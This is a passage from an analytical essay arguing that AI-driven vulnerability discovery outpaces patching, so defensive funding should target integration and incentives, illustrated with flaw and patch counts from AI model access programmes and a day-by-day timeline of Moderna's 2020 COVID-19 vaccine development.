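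Restricted access clearly limited a company that tests its clients' defences by attacking them. But these were exercises in attacking, so they don't show how often safeguards interrupt ordinary defence. Anthropic still lets all its customers use its public models to review code, look for flaws in their own source code, patch known problems and sort alerts. The hospital also doesn't need an AI company's permission to install a supplier's fix.

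The wait for access also varied between teams. A security team that qualifies for Defense Access may now wait a few days, which is short compared with the 43 days it might take to patch. A team outside Glasswing had to wait six months, from April to October, for Anthropic to widen direct access to its Mythos models, though the team could use less capable models in the meantime.

Glasswing partners, which had early access, reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic's open-source scanning found about 5,500 more by October. Together, these findings had led to just over 9,300 patches so far, or about seven for every 100 flaws, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*. One patch can fix several flaws, and the partners' figures come from only 33 organisations, which may not have reported every fix. Still, most of these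 flaws were in the partners' own systems, so owning the code doesn't seem to guarantee quick repair.

Anthropic has drawn a similar conclusion about access. When it launched its Cyber Mission on 8 October, Anthropic (2026) wrote that partners had found many flaws but that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". The mission includes on-site engineers for organisations that protect infrastructure, much as Detroit Edison once offered to install motors as well as supply the power. Hitachi (2026), a founding partner, says that infrastructure systems can't tolerate long shutdowns for patching. These engineers may find ways to shorten the shutdowns, but nobody has published results yet.

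### What to fund

The right use of money depends on which of the four limits applies.

| If the limit is | Money could pay for | Money would probably do little if it went to |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Training data and tests for tasks that models do badly, such as judging severity | More staff to install fixes for flaws that nobody can find yet |
| Access | Faster vetting, and products that give users a result without direct use of the model | A stronger model that the same defenders can't use |
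| Incentives | Independent scans to enforce deadlines, or insurance discounts for quick patching | Free tools for organisations with no reason to use them |
| Integration | Engineers, inventories, test systems, spare servers and shared security providers | More searching, when known flaws are already waiting for repair |

For most organisations that run other people's software, the evidence favours spending first on integration and incentives. They already have more fixes available than they install, and federal deadlines got agencies to patch faster without better AI models. Open-source projects need money for both maintainers' time and models that are better at judging how severe a flaw is. For firms that test power grids or flight systems, faster vetting may be the first priority.

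The categories also affect one another. If an insurer offers a discount for fast patching, a hospital may pay for a test system itself, in which case a charity won't need to fund it. But an incentive can't help a town council that has no money to act on it.

### A defence outside software: the Moderna vaccine

Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine is a useful test of whether the same reasoning applies beyond software. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on the vaccine's genetic sequence two days later. American regulators authorised it on 18 December, about eleven months after the genome's release. The 340 days after the design was ready break down like this:

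| Period in 2020 | Days | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| 13 January to 16 March | 63 | Making the first doses, animal tests and permission to begin human trials |
| 16 March to 27 July | 133 | Small trials of safety and dose, and preparation for a large trial |
| 27 July to 30 November | 126 | A trial with about 30,000 people, up to the request for authorisation |
| 30 November to 18 December | 18 | Regulators' review |

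A better AI for designing the vaccine could have saved at most two days. The two-day design itself depended on years of earlier research into related coronaviruses and this type of vaccine.

AI might have helped more with the later work. It could have drafted trial plans and applications, spotted problems in a production run, chosen places where infections were about to rise, and checked data as they came in. But it couldn't have made immune systems respond faster. Participants needed two doses 28 days apart, and regulators wanted at least half of them followed for two months after the second dose. Even if every volunteer had received a first dose on 27 July, the large trial would have needed about 88 days instead of 126. Enough participants also had to catch the virus for the trial to show whether the vaccine worked.

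Suppose, generously, that AI had halved the first two periods, filled the large trial on its first day and cut the review to three days. The total would have fallen from 340 days to about 190. Having a vaccine five months earlier could have saved a great many lives. But making doses and testing them in people would still have taken nearly all of the remaining six months.

Covid vaccines were authorised in the US in December 2020, but they protected people only after injection, just as an upstream patch protects people only after it's installed. Doses were scarce at first, and it took until April 2021 for every state to open vaccination to all adults. The wait would have been longer if the government hadn't paid companies to start large-scale production before the trial results were in. The government risked wasting that money, but paying early made doses available sooner without requiring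 a better vaccine.

Later boosters reached people with much less testing. In August 2022 American regulators authorised a version of Moderna's vaccine aimed at new Omicron variants, relying on human trials of earlier versions and animal data for the new one. They could skip another 30,000-person trial because the first one, and wide use since, had shown that this kind of vaccine worked. Similarly, a hospital that tests every patch for two weeks might stop doing so once it has seen a supplier's updates run safely for a year.
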